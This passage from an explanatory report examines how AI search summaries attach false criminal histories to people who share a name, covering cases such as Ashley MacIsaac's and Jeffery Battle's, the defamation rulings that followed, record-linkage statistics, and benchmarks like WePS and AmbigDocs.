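Even that low threshold does not justify removing every flagged page. If 1% of retrieved pages are satire, only about 6% of the pages flagged by the detector described earlier are satire, so the system should keep flagged pages unless it has other evidence. If 10% of retrieved pages are satire, the figure rises to 43%, and the system should leave flagged pages out.

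The harm from a mistake also depends on the subject. Suppressing one sincere page about food safety does little harm if twenty others give the same advice, but reporting a joke about what is safe to eat as fact could injure someone. Suppressing a page does much more harm when it is the only report of a public scandal. The calculation covers only using the page or dropping it, but attributing the claim and explaining the doubt will often do less harm than either.

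### Being found as satire

Removing satire altogether would also hurt satirists, who want people to find their work, and readers who want to know where a strange claim began. Someone who has heard that geologists recommend eating rocks needs to find The Onion's article, because it shows that the claim is a joke. ChatGPT, for example, attributed the condition "Kyloren syndrome" to a parody article.

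The controls Google describes let publishers keep satire out of its AI features, but don't let them ask Google to use a page only as satire. According to Google, a site can appear in these features only if it is included through Search Console, Google's tool for site owners, and each page must also be eligible to appear with a snippet. An encyclopedia could therefore block snippets for its April Fools' entries and keep the rest of its pages available. The EBU and BBC call for publishers to have more control over whether and how AI assistants use their work, and control over how it is used may matter more to a satirist.

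Opting out also does not remove copies. If The Onion had kept its article out of Google's AI features, the model could still have used ResFrac's page, but not the version with The Onion's name on it.

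## Documented cases of people confused with their namesakes

When an AI summary confuses people who share a name, the pages it draws on are sincere and usually accurate, so filters and labels for satire don't help. The best-documented cases all involve serious crimes, probably because a mistake about someone's hobbies or former employer rarely makes the news.

### Ashley MacIsaac's cancelled concert

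Ashley MacIsaac is a Canadian fiddler from Cape Breton, Nova Scotia, who became famous in the 1990s for mixing Celtic music with hip hop and punk. He planned to play on 19 December 2025 for the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, but its leaders cancelled the concert. MacIsaac said the chief told him he could not come, citing "your past criminal convictions", according to Mixmag's *Canadian artist's gig cancelled after AI wrongly identifies him*.

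The First Nation's leaders had seen a Google AI Overview falsely stating that MacIsaac had been convicted of sexual assault and internet luring. By his account, it also wrongly said he was on the national sex offender registry. According to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025), his only public record of trouble with the law is for cannabis possession more than 20 years ago, for which he received a discharge. The First Nation apologised, blamed "mistaken identity caused by an AI error" and said he would be welcome to perform there in future.

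The convictions apparently belonged to a man in another Atlantic province, Newfoundland and Labrador. Reports differ on how much of MacIsaac's name this man shares. Blunt's *Canadian Musician Ashley MacIsaac's Concert Cancelled After AI Wrongly Labels Him* refers to a man with "the same name", and Godin's *AI misinformation leads to 'mistaken identity,' concert cancellation for Cape Breton fiddler* to someone with "a similar name". The Globe and Mail mentions only a shared surname, as does The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025). Blunt cites MacIsaac's interview with The Canadian Press, so "the same name" is probably a loose paraphrase of "the same last name". The two men most likely share only a surname, although none of these reports gives the other man's first name.

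If so, this was a worse mistake than confusing two people called John Smith, because the men had different first names. It may have happened because news reports usually give a person's full name once and then use the surname, so a passage from the middle of a court report might say only "MacIsaac".

Google changed its results within days, and a search for MacIsaac's name alone stopped producing an AI biography. But The Globe and Mail found that a search for his name and a town connected to the other man still returned a summary saying he had been "convicted of sexual assault". Pages about the other man probably matched that query well. The summary later disappeared too. A Google spokesperson said the company uses cases in which its features "misinterpret web content or miss some context" to improve its systems, but did not explain what had gone wrong in this one.

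By May 2026, overviews for MacIsaac's name mentioned the earlier error. National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026) reports that a search for the other man's offences produced a warning that those offences had been wrongly linked to the musician. News coverage had probably given Google's systems pages that distinguished the two men, much as reports about the hot-dog hoax filled that data void. Someone without a public profile would be unlikely to get such coverage.

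MacIsaac sued Google in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice in February 2026 for at least $1.5 million. He argued that Google was liable for the statements, for their foreseeable repetition by others and for the defective design of AI Overviews. He also claimed that Google had never contacted him, apologised or made a full retraction, according to rdnewsNOW's *Alleged defamation* (2026), but The Canadian Press had reported in December that MacIsaac said Google had apologised.

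The case ended before any court tested these claims. CBC's *Musician Ashley MacIsaac ends lawsuit over Google AI summary* (2026) reported in August that MacIsaac had filed a notice of discontinuance, which a claimant uses to drop a case. Ridder's *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (2026) dates the notice to 29 July and says it contains no further details, as is standard. Neither MacIsaac nor Google answered questions about it, so it is not publicly known whether they settled.

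### Two men called Battle

In 2023, Microsoft's search engine Bing combined information about two Americans in one summary. Jeffery Battle is an Air Force veteran, businessman and adjunct professor who calls himself "The Aerospace Professor". According to Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft*, Jeffrey Leon Battle belonged to the "Portland Seven", a group that tried to join the Taliban after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

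Bing's summary began with the professor's career and then stated that "Battle" had received an 18-year prison sentence for seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, quoted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT-Powered Bing Sued for Libel Over Its AI-Induced Hallucinations*, knew of no other website that connected the two men. Bing therefore seems to have created the link itself rather than copied it. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* uses the case as an example of statements that are individually accurate but false when combined.

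The summary also spelled the professor's first name "Jeffrey", like the other man's, which removed one of the few visible differences between the names. A reader who knew only the summary could not have noticed the mismatch.

According to Battle's complaint, quoted in BCLP's *AI and your business libel risks*, the summary also linked to the Wikipedia page for Jeffrey Leon Battle. It carried a notice that AI had written the text from multiple online sources, which readers could find through the "Learn more" links. Anyone who followed the Wikipedia link could have spotted the mix-up from the different spelling and the middle name. But the link may also have reassured readers, since they would have read there that a man called Battle had gone to prison.

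Battle sued Microsoft in July 2023 without a lawyer. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, he sought $25 million and the permanent removal of the false information from Bing. His claims included libel, negligence and product liability, and covered Microsoft's chatbot Copilot as well as Bing.

In *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024), the US District Court for the District of Maryland did not consider whether the summary was defamatory. It sent the dispute to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge or jury. Battle had held a Microsoft account since December 2003, and Microsoft's terms of service require account holders to arbitrate disputes about its services, including Bing and Copilot. Microsoft said he had clicked to accept the latest terms on 12 October 2023, three months after he sued. On 23 October 2024, the court paused the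 lawsuit until the arbitration was over. BCLP says the public may never learn the result.

This ruling depended on Battle's Microsoft account. The court noted that people only have to arbitrate disputes they have agreed to arbitrate, so Microsoft could not use the same argument against someone who had never accepted its terms.

### A photograph beside a murderer's biography

Search engines confused people with their namesakes even before they used language models to write answers. In June 2021, a former colleague told Hristo Georgiev, a software engineer in Zurich, that Google was presenting him as a serial killer. A search for his name showed his photograph beside text from a Wikipedia article about another Hristo Georgiev, a Bulgarian murderer and rapist known as "The Sadist" (Android Authority, *Google turned a man into a serial killer*, 2021).

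The photograph and text appeared in a knowledge panel, a box of facts that Google's software assembles from its Knowledge Graph and other sources. The panel wrongly paired text about the killer with a photograph of the engineer, an error that didn't require a language model. Georgiev opened the Wikipedia article and found no picture of himself, according to Futurism's *Googling Serial Killers*.

Search Engine Journal suggests that Google's algorithm matched the two men because they shared a name and both came from Bulgaria. This is plausible, but Google has not publicly confirmed it. Georgiev pointed out that "literally hundreds" of other people have his name, so a shared name and country are very weak evidence of identity and would have a low match weight in record linkage.

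The dates should have ruled out the match. The killer had died by firing squad in 1980, according to a Vox report reposted by Anonvox (2021). TAG24's *Baffled man discovers Google listed him as a "Sadist" serial killer* reports that the engineer had left university only a year or two before the error.

Other knowledge panels contained similar but less harmful errors. Google showed a photograph of the wrong Malcom Glenn above one panel, and pictures of Melissa Bell of the broadcaster CNN in the panel for Melissa Bell of the news site Vox, according to the Information Professionals Association's *The Google Feature Magnifying Disinformation*. Both women worked in news, so adding "journalist" to the search might not have helped.

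A panel at least keeps the photograph and the text separate, so a reader can check each one. An AI summary can combine two sources into consecutive sentences about "Battle" without showing which man each sentence describes.

### What a careful reader could have checked

The table compares the four pairs for which the reports give enough detail.

| People confused | What they shared | What differed | What a reader could have checked |
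|---|---|---|---|
| Ashley MacIsaac and a man in Newfoundland and Labrador | Surname, ties to Atlantic Canada | Probably first name; home province | The full name and town in the original news reports |
| Jeffery Battle and Jeffrey Leon Battle | Surname, nearly the same first name, country | Spelling, middle name, career | The linked Wikipedia page, and whether a long prison sentence fitted the professor's career |
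| Hristo Georgiev the engineer and Hristo Georgiev the killer | Full name, Bulgarian origin | Age, occupation, country of residence | The killer's death in 1980 |
| Melissa Bell of CNN and Melissa Bell of Vox | Full name, industry | Employer, appearance | Photographs on the employers' websites |

In both the Battle and Georgiev cases, the search engine linked to a page that contained evidence against the match. Comparing names alone would have missed that evidence, but the dates would have been enough to catch the Georgiev error.

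MacIsaac's case would have been harder for a reader to resolve. He came from Cape Breton but was living in Windsor, Ontario, so a court report that named a different town could still have been about him. A different first name would have been much stronger evidence that the report concerned someone else.

People also have to doubt a summary before they will check it. Clifton van der Linden, who studies AI-generated misinformation at McMaster University, told The Globe and Mail that search engines are changing from "information navigators to narrators" and there is evidence that ordinary users see their summaries as authoritative. Community leaders who read that a performer is a sex offender also have reason to act quickly.

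The subject of a false summary may not learn of it until someone else mentions it. MacIsaac found out because the First Nation explained why it was cancelling, and Georgiev because a former colleague wrote to him. MacIsaac worried that other promoters might already have decided not to book him without saying why. An employer or landlord who rejects an applicant without giving a reason leaves even less evidence, so the known cases probably leave out many private individuals.

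Businesses can share names too, and a customer who reads about another company's fraud may buy elsewhere without saying why. Errors in a person's favor are also likely to go unreported. If a summary credits a convicted fraudster with a respected namesake's career, the fraudster has little reason to report it.

### A false career under a real name

The FBI's case against an Oregon man who posed as an American football player involved no namesake. The man used his own name and invented a football career. The case looks similar to the others because Google's AI Overviews again gave someone a false biography.

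According to Dupré, he presented himself on Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn as an injured receiver for the San Francisco 49ers. He told some women instead that he was a rich Swiss property developer. The FBI alleges that he met women through dating apps, that an 18-year-old accomplice posed as his financial adviser, and that the pair persuaded at least 26 women in four states to put money into fake investments.

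Some of the women became suspicious and searched for him online. Because of his false posts, according to the court document, search engines and AI "occasionally stated" that he was a 49ers player. He also posted a screenshot of an AI Overview that described him as a wide receiver for the team. He could then offer the overview as independent confirmation of his posts, even though it was based on them. The quoted passage does not establish that he wrote the posts to fool AI systems. He may have written them for the women and discovered later that Google's systems repeated them.

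A system that identified people perfectly would still have used the posts, because they were all about the man the women were searching for. To avoid the error, it needed to detect that every claim came from the man himself and look for him on the team's official roster. In the MacIsaac case, by contrast, checking court records would have confirmed that the conviction was real, but not that it belonged to the fiddler.

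### What courts have decided

Neither the Battle nor the MacIsaac case produced a ruling on whether a search company is liable for a summary that combines two people. Haynes Boone counts only a handful of reported cases alleging defamation by AI, most of them settled or still in progress. Courts have gone further in some cases about other kinds of error.

In May 2025, a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit brought by Mark Walters, a radio host. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and ChatGPT falsely stated that the complaint accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement. According to Covington's *Georgia court dismisses defamation suit against AI developer OpenAI* (2025), the court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as fact. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations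 and defamation liability*, considers the grounds fairly conventional but argues that the judgment raises wider questions about publication, reliance and AI disclaimers.

The reasoning may not apply to someone who looks up a musician before a concert. The journalist was researching a specific document, whereas the First Nation's leaders read an unrequested biography at the top of a search page and acted on it. Google's overviews often carry a small notice that AI responses may include mistakes, but MacIsaac told the National Post that such disclaimers "aren't what people see".

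In July 2026, a Delaware judge allowed the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to proceed with a defamation case against Google over its earlier chatbot, Bard. Starbuck alleges that Bard spread false sexual assault accusations about him and wrongly linked him to a white supremacist. The judge called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law" but said that ordinary precedents governed its early stages, according to Claims Journal (2026). The decision does not establish that Google defamed him.

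In *Crookes v. Newton* (2011), the Supreme Court of Canada held that linking to a defamatory page does not count as publishing it, as long as the link does not repeat or endorse the defamation. Howard Winkler, a defamation lawyer who was not involved in MacIsaac's case, told the National Post that this protection would probably not cover an AI Overview, because Google writes and publishes the summary itself. MacIsaac dropped his lawsuit, which could have tested that argument.

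Earlier in 2026, Quebec's Court of Appeal ordered Google to pay a businessman $1.5 million for continuing to index a link to a false claim that he had been convicted of child molestation. He had already given Google proof that the claim was false. Winkler doubted that the decision would have much influence outside Quebec, because it relied on a provincial law that can make online intermediaries liable once they know that someone is using their services unlawfully. Such a rule would also be of limited use to someone like MacIsaac, who learned of the summary only after losing a concert because of it.

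## How record linkage decides whether two records concern the same person

*Record linkage* is the statistical theory of deciding whether two records describe the same entity. Governments have long had this problem because they keep records about one person in many separate files. A reader who compares a musician's biography with a court report has the same problem, and must judge how much a shared surname, a different town or an unmentioned occupation should count.

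*(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) traces record linkage to a 1946 paper by Dunn, who imagined each person's life as a book with its pages scattered among different offices. Dunn expected birth certificate numbers to link the pages. Most web pages have no such number, so linking them means comparing names, places and dates that may be wrong.

The first computer solution came from Canada. Newcombe, Kennedy and colleagues (1959), in *Automatic Linkage of Vital Records*, compared 34,138 births in British Columbia in 1955 with 114,471 marriages there in the ten years to 1955, to match children with their parents. Clerks had misspelled surnames, swapped first and middle names and recorded wrong ages. About 10% of the correct links for live births contained a discrepancy, so requiring perfect agreement would have missed them.

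Checking every birth record against every marriage record would have taken about 3.9 billion comparisons. The computer therefore compared two records only if they had the same phonetic codes for both the husband's surname and the wife's maiden name, a shortcut now called blocking. It then scored the other details. The method found about 98.3% of the true links, and about 0.7% of the links it made were false.

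### How much each detail counts

The score depends on two probabilities for each field, such as name or birthplace:

- m is the chance that the field agrees if the two records concern the same person.
- u is the chance that it agrees if they concern different people.

Agreement and disagreement then change the score as follows:

agreement adds log₂(m / u)

disagreement adds log₂((1 − m) / (1 − u))

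Each of these numbers is a *match weight*. A weight of +1 doubles the odds that the records concern the same person, a weight of −1 halves them, and a weight of +10 multiplies them by about 1,000. Because the weights are logarithms, the computer can add the evidence from different fields instead of multiplying it.

*The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the widely used linkage program Splink, describes m as a measure of data quality and u as a measure of coincidence. In its example, two records of the same person give the same date of birth 98% of the time (m). If people's ages are spread evenly over about 30 years, two different people share a date of birth about once in 10,000 comparisons (u). Agreement on date of birth then adds 13.3 points to the pair's match score, and disagreement subtracts 5.6.

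A field can be much more useful for ruling out a match than for confirming one. Two strangers have about a 50% chance of being the same sex. If two records of the same person agree on sex 98% of the time, agreement adds only 1 point to the match score, but disagreement takes away 4.6.

A missing detail doesn't count for or against a match. In the earlier invented example, the newspaper report about Dora Tanswick's insurance fraud might not mention her job. That omission wouldn't help decide whether she was the dentist.

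Two records can also disagree and still concern the same person, because records contain errors. Binette and Steorts describe an "exact match" law in the US state of Georgia under which a typing error or a different spelling of the same name could put someone's voter registration on hold.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a court report names a convicted person, and a biography on another website has the same name. The numbers below are invented. Assume that the convicted person is one of 1,000,000 people, any of whom could be the subject of the biography. Before anyone compares the details, the odds that the two pages concern the same person are about one in a million. Each detail multiplies those odds:

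new odds = old odds × m / u for agreement, or × (1 − m) / (1 − u) for disagreement

probability = odds / (1 + odds)

| Evidence | m | u | Match weight | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name agrees | 0.95 | 0.000004 | +17.9 | 0.24 | 19% |
| Region agrees | 0.9 | 0.02 | +5.5 | 10.7 | 91% |
| Occupation disagrees | 0.8 | 0.001 | −2.3 | 2.1 | 68% |

Agreement on this rare name multiplies the odds of a match by 237,500, but the chance of a match is still only 19%, because about four other people in a population of a million would have the same name. Agreement on region rules out most of them.

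The difference in occupation lowers the probability less than one might expect, because m is only 0.8. People change jobs, and a newspaper may call someone a "businessman" whose own website says "consultant". The final probability of 68% is too low to justify publishing a criminal allegation. If a search company attached convictions to 100 people on evidence this strong, about 32 would be innocent.

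A date of birth would help much more. With Splink's figures, matching dates would raise the probability that the two records concern the same person from 68% to above 99.99%, and different dates would lower it to about 4%.

The probability that two records concern the same person also depends on the size of the population. Among ten million people, about 40 others would share the name, and the same three comparisons would give 18% instead of 68%. Newcombe and colleagues expected this effect in their own files, with the share of false links growing in proportion to the number of marriages searched.

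### Two thresholds and a middle zone

Ten years later, two statisticians at Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics turned this method into a formal theory. Fellegi and Sunter (1969), in *Theory for Record Linkage*, allowed three decisions about a pair of records: link them, don't link them, or call them a possible link and have a person look. Whoever uses the method first chooses two error rates:

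μ = the chance of linking records that concern different people

λ = the chance of rejecting records that concern the same person

The user next lists every possible pattern of agreement and disagreement, ordered from the highest ratio of m to u to the lowest. Starting at the top, the user accepts patterns as links until the next one would take the total u above μ. Starting at the bottom, the user rejects patterns until the next one would take the total m above λ. People review the record pairs whose patterns fall in between. In practice, a program needs only the match weights at the two boundaries, which it uses as thresholds.

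The three fields in the invented example can agree or disagree in eight patterns. Suppose the user will accept at most one false link per 100 court reports, each compared with a million people, and is willing to reject up to 2% of true matches.

| Name | Region | Occupation | Share of true matches | Wrong people per million | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | 68.4% | 0.00008 | Link |
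| Agrees | Differs | Agrees | 7.6% | 0.004 | Link |
| Agrees | Agrees | Differs | 17.1% | 0.08 | Review |
| Agrees | Differs | Differs | 1.9% | 3.9 | Review |
| Differs | Agrees | Agrees | 3.6% | 20 | Review |
| Differs | Differs | Agrees | 0.4% | 980 | Don't link |
| Differs | Agrees | Differs | 0.9% | 19,980 | Don't link |
| Differs | Differs | Differs | 0.1% | 979,016 | Don't link |

The pair from the worked example has the third pattern, so it goes to a reviewer. Linking all such pairs automatically would produce about eight false links per 100 reports, well over the limit. Altogether, the reviewer would see about 24 wrong people for each report, and the right person 23% of the time.

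Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule using the same comparisons can leave fewer pairs for human review than this one without making more errors of at least one kind. They chose this goal because review was expensive, and a method that sent most pairs to a clerk would be of little use.

The proof doesn't establish that the chosen error rates are acceptable or that the estimates of m and u are right. It also doesn't depend on how common true matches are, because μ is a rate among wrong pairs only and λ is a rate among right pairs only. A small μ can therefore be misleading, because if the convicted person does not appear on any of the websites searched, every link the system makes will be wrong.

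Binette and Steorts describe an alternative that Tepping proposed in 1968, which is to choose the decision with the lowest expected loss. The earlier calculation about leaving out possible satire used the same reasoning. If wrongly attaching a conviction to someone is 100 times as bad as leaving out a true one, linking is better only when the probability that the records concern the same person is above 99%. Tepping also included human review as an option, which is best when its expected loss is lower than that of either linking or not linking.

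The theory is still in everyday use. Splink, a free program for linking large files, applies it by estimating m and u from the records themselves, so no one has to label true matches first. Real World Data Science (2023) reports that people have used Splink to match individuals, companies, financial transactions and court cases.

### Why rare names count for more

When two records agree on a value, the agreement is stronger evidence of a match if few people have that value. Newcombe and colleagues gave the example of a husband and wife's birthplaces. In a file of British Columbia records, agreement that both were born in British Columbia meant little, but agreement that he was born in Switzerland and she was born in New Zealand meant a great deal.

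They also found a simple approximation for the match weight when two records agree on a name. If a fraction p of people have the name, two records of one person both contain it with probability roughly p, while two unrelated records both contain it with probability p². The ratio is 1/p, so the match weight is about −log₂ p. Agreement on a name ten times rarer raises the weight by 3.3 points.

The table repeats the invented example for names of different frequencies.

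| Expected namesakes in a million people | Name agrees | Region also agrees | Occupation differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.2% | 10% | 2% |
| 4 | 19% | 91% | 68% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 99% | 96% |

Two pages that agree on name and region probably still concern different people if they share the common name. If they share the rarest name, they almost certainly concern the same person, and a difference in occupation barely lowers that probability.

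The relevant frequency is that of the name as written on the page. Binette and Steorts cite research that found 15,980 publications in MEDLINE, a database of medical papers, with an author listed as "J. Lee". Full first names would have made many of these people easy to tell apart. A court report that uses only a surname after its opening paragraph causes the same difficulty, and this may have contributed to the error about Ashley MacIsaac.

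A name that is rare nationally may be common in one town or family, so a match there is less certain than the name's national frequency suggests.

### Clues that overlap

Adding up match weights is correct only if the fields are independent. When two records concern different people, agreeing on name by chance must not make them more likely to agree on region. When they concern the same person, an error in one field must not make an error in another more likely. Splink's *Fast probabilistic data linkage at scale* gives two examples of fields that break this rule. City is almost perfectly correlated with postcode, and gender is highly correlated with first name.

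The effect can be large. Suppose half of the people with the name in the worked example live in the same region, perhaps because they descend from the same few families. Two people who share the name then have a 0.5 chance of also sharing the region, instead of 0.02. Agreement on region multiplies the odds by 1.8 instead of 45, and the probability after both agreements is 30% instead of 91%. The difference in occupation lowers it to 8% instead of 68%.

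Google's confusion of the two Hristo Georgievs probably involved this kind of overlap. Someone with a Bulgarian name is quite likely to come from Bulgaria, so the shared country added little evidence beyond the shared name.

A system can also count the same fact twice. If it took the region from both the text of the court report and the name of the local newspaper, and treated these as separate clues, the probability in the example would rise from 91% to 99.8% without any new evidence. Similarly, ten newspapers that reprint one agency report provide only one piece of evidence about where someone lives.

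Fellegi and Sunter believed their method would cope well with such overlaps if the files contained enough identifying information. A 2019 study described by Binette and Steorts partly supports them. Allowing for dependence between fields made models more accurate when the fields distinguished people poorly, but made little difference when they distinguished people well. Web pages about private individuals often contain only a name, a town and perhaps an age, so they are more like the first case.

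Records of family members are especially hard to tell apart because they share many details. Binette and Steorts discuss two records from a list of people killed in El Salvador's civil war. The names are similar, though one is shorter and badly misspelled, and the date and place of death are identical. The records might concern one man, or a father and son who died together. Binette and Steorts write that in many such cases, one can only estimate the probability that two records concern the same person.

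### How one wrong link spreads

Linkage programs usually compare records in pairs, but the goal is to find all the records that belong to one person. If record A matches B, and B matches C, then A and C must also concern the same person. When a program applies this rule, one wrong match can lead to many more.

Suppose a dental practice's website has a page about a dentist named Dora Tanswick, and a court report describes a fraud committed by another woman with the same name. The two pages name different towns and would not match if compared directly. A third page, the results of a charity run, lists a "D. Tanswick" without a town. It resembles the practice's page because both mention a dental charity, and it resembles the court report because the ages fit. If the system accepts both links, it treats all three pages as being about one person and connects the dentist to the fraud.

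A false link does more damage when it joins larger groups. If one person has ten pages and another has eight, a single false link between them puts 80 wrong pairs of pages into one group. A system can guard against this by comparing whole groups before joining them, but Binette and Steorts note that formal methods for keeping all links consistent can be complex and slow, especially with more than two databases.

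Organisations often combine each group of linked records into one representative record, a step called canonicalization. If a group mixes two people, the combined record may list one person's job and the other's conviction, much like Bing's summary of the two men named Battle.

### Sorting web pages by person

*The SemEval-2007 WePS Evaluation* (Artiles, Gonzalo and Sekine, 2007) introduced Web People Search (WePS), a public contest that tested a web version of this problem. Each system received up to 100 of the top search engine results for a person's name and had to group them by real person, without being told how many people the results covered.

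The problem matters because many searches are for people. Artiles reports in *Web People Search (WePS)* that between 11% and 17% of web queries included a person's name, and 4% were only a name.

The 30 test names came from Wikipedia, a list of conference participants and the US census. The pages for each name concerned about 46 different people on average, but the number was hard to predict. All the results for "Dekang Lin", a computer scientist, concerned one person, while 100 pages for "William Dickson" concerned 91. The training names averaged only about 11 people each, so systems that tuned their thresholds on the training data could easily go wrong on the test.

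Artiles and colleagues found that a name's frequency in the census didn't reliably predict how many different people its search results would cover. One famous person can push everyone else with the name off the first pages of results. This affects AI summaries too, because the system may retrieve very few pages about a private individual who shares a celebrity's name.

People grouped the pages by hand to provide the correct answers. They relied on objective facts such as dates, occupations and the names of relatives, and excluded a page when it didn't contain enough information to decide. They excluded about 15 of the 99 pages for each name, some of them because the name wasn't on the page. Pages that concerned several people with the name, such as a bookseller's list of works by different authors, went into more than one group.

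The contest used two measures. *Purity* is the share of pages that concern the main person in their group, so it falls when a system mixes people together. *Inverse purity* falls when a system scatters one person's pages among several groups. The best of the 16 systems had a purity of 0.72, so about 28% of pages were in a group that mainly concerned somebody else. Its inverse purity was 0.88, and its combined score was 0.78.

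A method that put every page in its own group scored 0.61, better than nine of the 16 systems, because many people appeared on only one page. Putting all the pages for a name in one group scored 0.40. Its purity was only 0.29, so assuming every result concerned the most prominent person would have been wrong for about seven pages in ten. Modern systems may do much better than the 2007 systems, but they still have to process names shared by dozens of people.

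### The B-cubed score

For the next contest, in which 19 teams took part, the organisers ranked systems by a different measure called B-cubed, as Artiles (2008), in *Table of results of the clustering task*, told the participants. Bagga and Baldwin (1998), in *Entity-Based Cross-Document Coreferencing Using the Vector Space Model*, had introduced it for a similar task. It scores every page separately and then takes the average:

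precision of a page = pages in its group about the same person / all pages in its group

recall of a page = pages in its group about the same person / all pages about that person

The count for each page includes the page itself. Low precision means the system has grouped different people's pages together, and low recall means it has split one person's pages into separate groups.

*A fast and integrative algorithm for clustering performance evaluation* (2021) illustrates measures of clustering performance with eight mentions of a name that belong to three people. An imaginary search for "Dora Tanswick" could likewise return eight pages, three about a potter, two about a dentist and three about a woman who committed fraud. A system might group the potter's pages correctly but put the other five together.

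Each of the potter's three pages has a precision of 1. Each of the dentist's two pages has a precision of 2/5, because two of the five pages in the group are about her. Each page about the fraud has a precision of 3/5. The average is:

precision = (3 × 1 + 2 × 2/5 + 3 × 3/5) / 8 = 5.6 / 8 = 0.70

Recall is 1, since the system kept each woman's pages together. To combine the two, the contest used the F-measure, in which α sets the importance of precision:

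F = 1 / (α / precision + (1 − α) / recall)

| How the system groups the eight pages | Precision | Recall | F with α = 0.5 | F with α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist and fraud together, potter separate | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Every page separate | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| All pages together | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.37 |

With equal weights, the system that mixes the dentist with the fraud scores 0.82. Romano and Giuliano (2009), in *XMedia*, reported a lower score, 0.72, for their entry on the contest's real data. The system that keeps every page separate, and so never connects the dentist with a crime, also scores lower than the one that mixes them. When precision is weighted much more heavily, the system that keeps pages separate scores higher of the two.

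The choice of α therefore depends on who would suffer from a mistake. The organisers of the first contest also published scores with α at 0.2, reasoning that a user can easily ignore a few wrong pages in a group but would have to search many groups for missing ones. *Combining Evaluation Metrics via the Unanimous Improvement Ratio* (Amigó, Gonzalo and colleagues, 2014) points out that a company offering a people search service would want a high α, because mixing the profiles of a criminal and a doctor might lead to a lawsuit. A high α is even more important for an AI summary, because its reader sees one paragraph and has no separate pages to ignore.

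### Where AI summaries differ

A search for a name works much like blocking, because it groups pages that already share the name. Within those results, the name cannot help tell people apart, and a system that treated it as fresh evidence would count it twice. The remaining evidence has to come from places, dates, jobs and relatives.

Web pages don't store these details in fixed fields. Binette and Steorts explain that an organisation has to break free text into standard parts, such as street, town and state, before linking records. According to Splink's documentation, the program isn't designed for records that consist of a single column of miscellaneous words, and web pages are closer to that format. To compare occupations, a system must first find them, then decide whether "runs a surgery in Eastmere" and "dentist" agree. Systems in the third WePS contest, in 2010, had to collect facts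 as well as group pages, and the organisers noted that a system could extract every fact correctly and still merge the wrong profiles.

Free text also has advantages. A language model can infer from it that someone could not have been treating patients while in prison, even if no database has a field for that conflict. Fellegi and Sunter's theory could include such a clue only if somebody had defined the comparison beforehand and estimated how often it occurs by chance.

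Those estimates are hard to make for the web. Fellegi and Sunter assumed that a person's chance of being in the files was unrelated to the details being compared. On the web, fame, occupation and criminal convictions all affect how much people write about someone, so the frequency of a name or job in the population may be a poor guide to its frequency in search results. Different pages also leave out different details. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) notes that the right thresholds change with each pattern of missing data, so a single threshold for all pages is hard to justify.

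The largest difference is that a linkage program calculates a score for each pair of records, compares it with a threshold and can send a doubtful pair to a person. In the simple form of RAG, the model writes its answer from the passages it receives, and no separate step estimates whether they concern the same person. Google may calculate such probabilities elsewhere in its systems, for example when it matches pages to its Knowledge Graph, but outsiders can't see the scores or what happens to a doubtful match. No clerk checks the answer before the user reads it, so the summary may combine two pages that a census office would have set aside for review and present them as facts about one person.

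## How language models combine documents about different people with one name

Researchers can test how a language model handles namesakes without using a search engine. They give it passages about several people who share a name and check how it assigns the facts to each person.

*AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) is a test of this kind with 36,098 questions. The researchers started from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that a name could refer to, including articles about temples, lakes and albums as well as people. They cut the articles into 100-word passages and, for each name, picked two passages about different entities that shared a run of four to nine words. They set these limits because a shorter overlap suggested that the passages had no topic in common, while a longer one suggested that they were nearly identical.

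GPT-4 then wrote questions that the two passages answered differently. A smaller model trained on those questions wrote most of the set, and Lee and colleagues then searched the remaining passages for more answers. The questions have an average of 2.92 answers each. In a hand check of 100 questions, 4% had wrong answers and 2% had passages that discussed more than one of the namesakes.

### The two senators called Grundy

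Lee and colleagues asked five language models when Senator Grundy served in the United States Senate. The passages for this question describe both Felix Grundy, who served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy, who served from 1929 to 1930. Lee and colleagues sort answers into five types, and the models' answers fell into four of these.

| Type | What the model does | Answer about Senator Grundy |
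|---|---|---|
| Complete | Gives every answer and identifies the person each belongs to | GPT-4 gave both men's names and dates |
| Partial | Gives some of the answers and identifies the people | Mistral 7B gave only Felix Grundy's dates, with his full name |
| Ambiguous | Gives one answer without identifying the person | GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B gave Felix's dates for "Senator Grundy" |
| Merged | Gives several answers without keeping the people apart | Llama 2 7B had one senator serving from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838 |
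| No answer | Declines to answer | None |

In the merged answer, the senator's second term begins a century before his first, although every date comes from the passages. Lee and colleagues consider merged answers the most harmful type, and the invented summary about Dora Tanswick is one. An ambiguous answer can be useful when almost everyone who types the name means the same person.

Each passage appeared under the title of its Wikipedia article, such as "Felix Grundy". This gave the models some help that a search system may not provide.

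### Measuring whether facts stay with their owners

To score the answers automatically, Lee and colleagues introduced *entity-answer recall*. For each person, it multiplies the share of the distinguishing name that appears in the model's answer by the share of the correct fact that appears there, and then takes the average:

entity-answer recall = (1/m) × Σ R(nameᵢ, y) × R(factᵢ, y)

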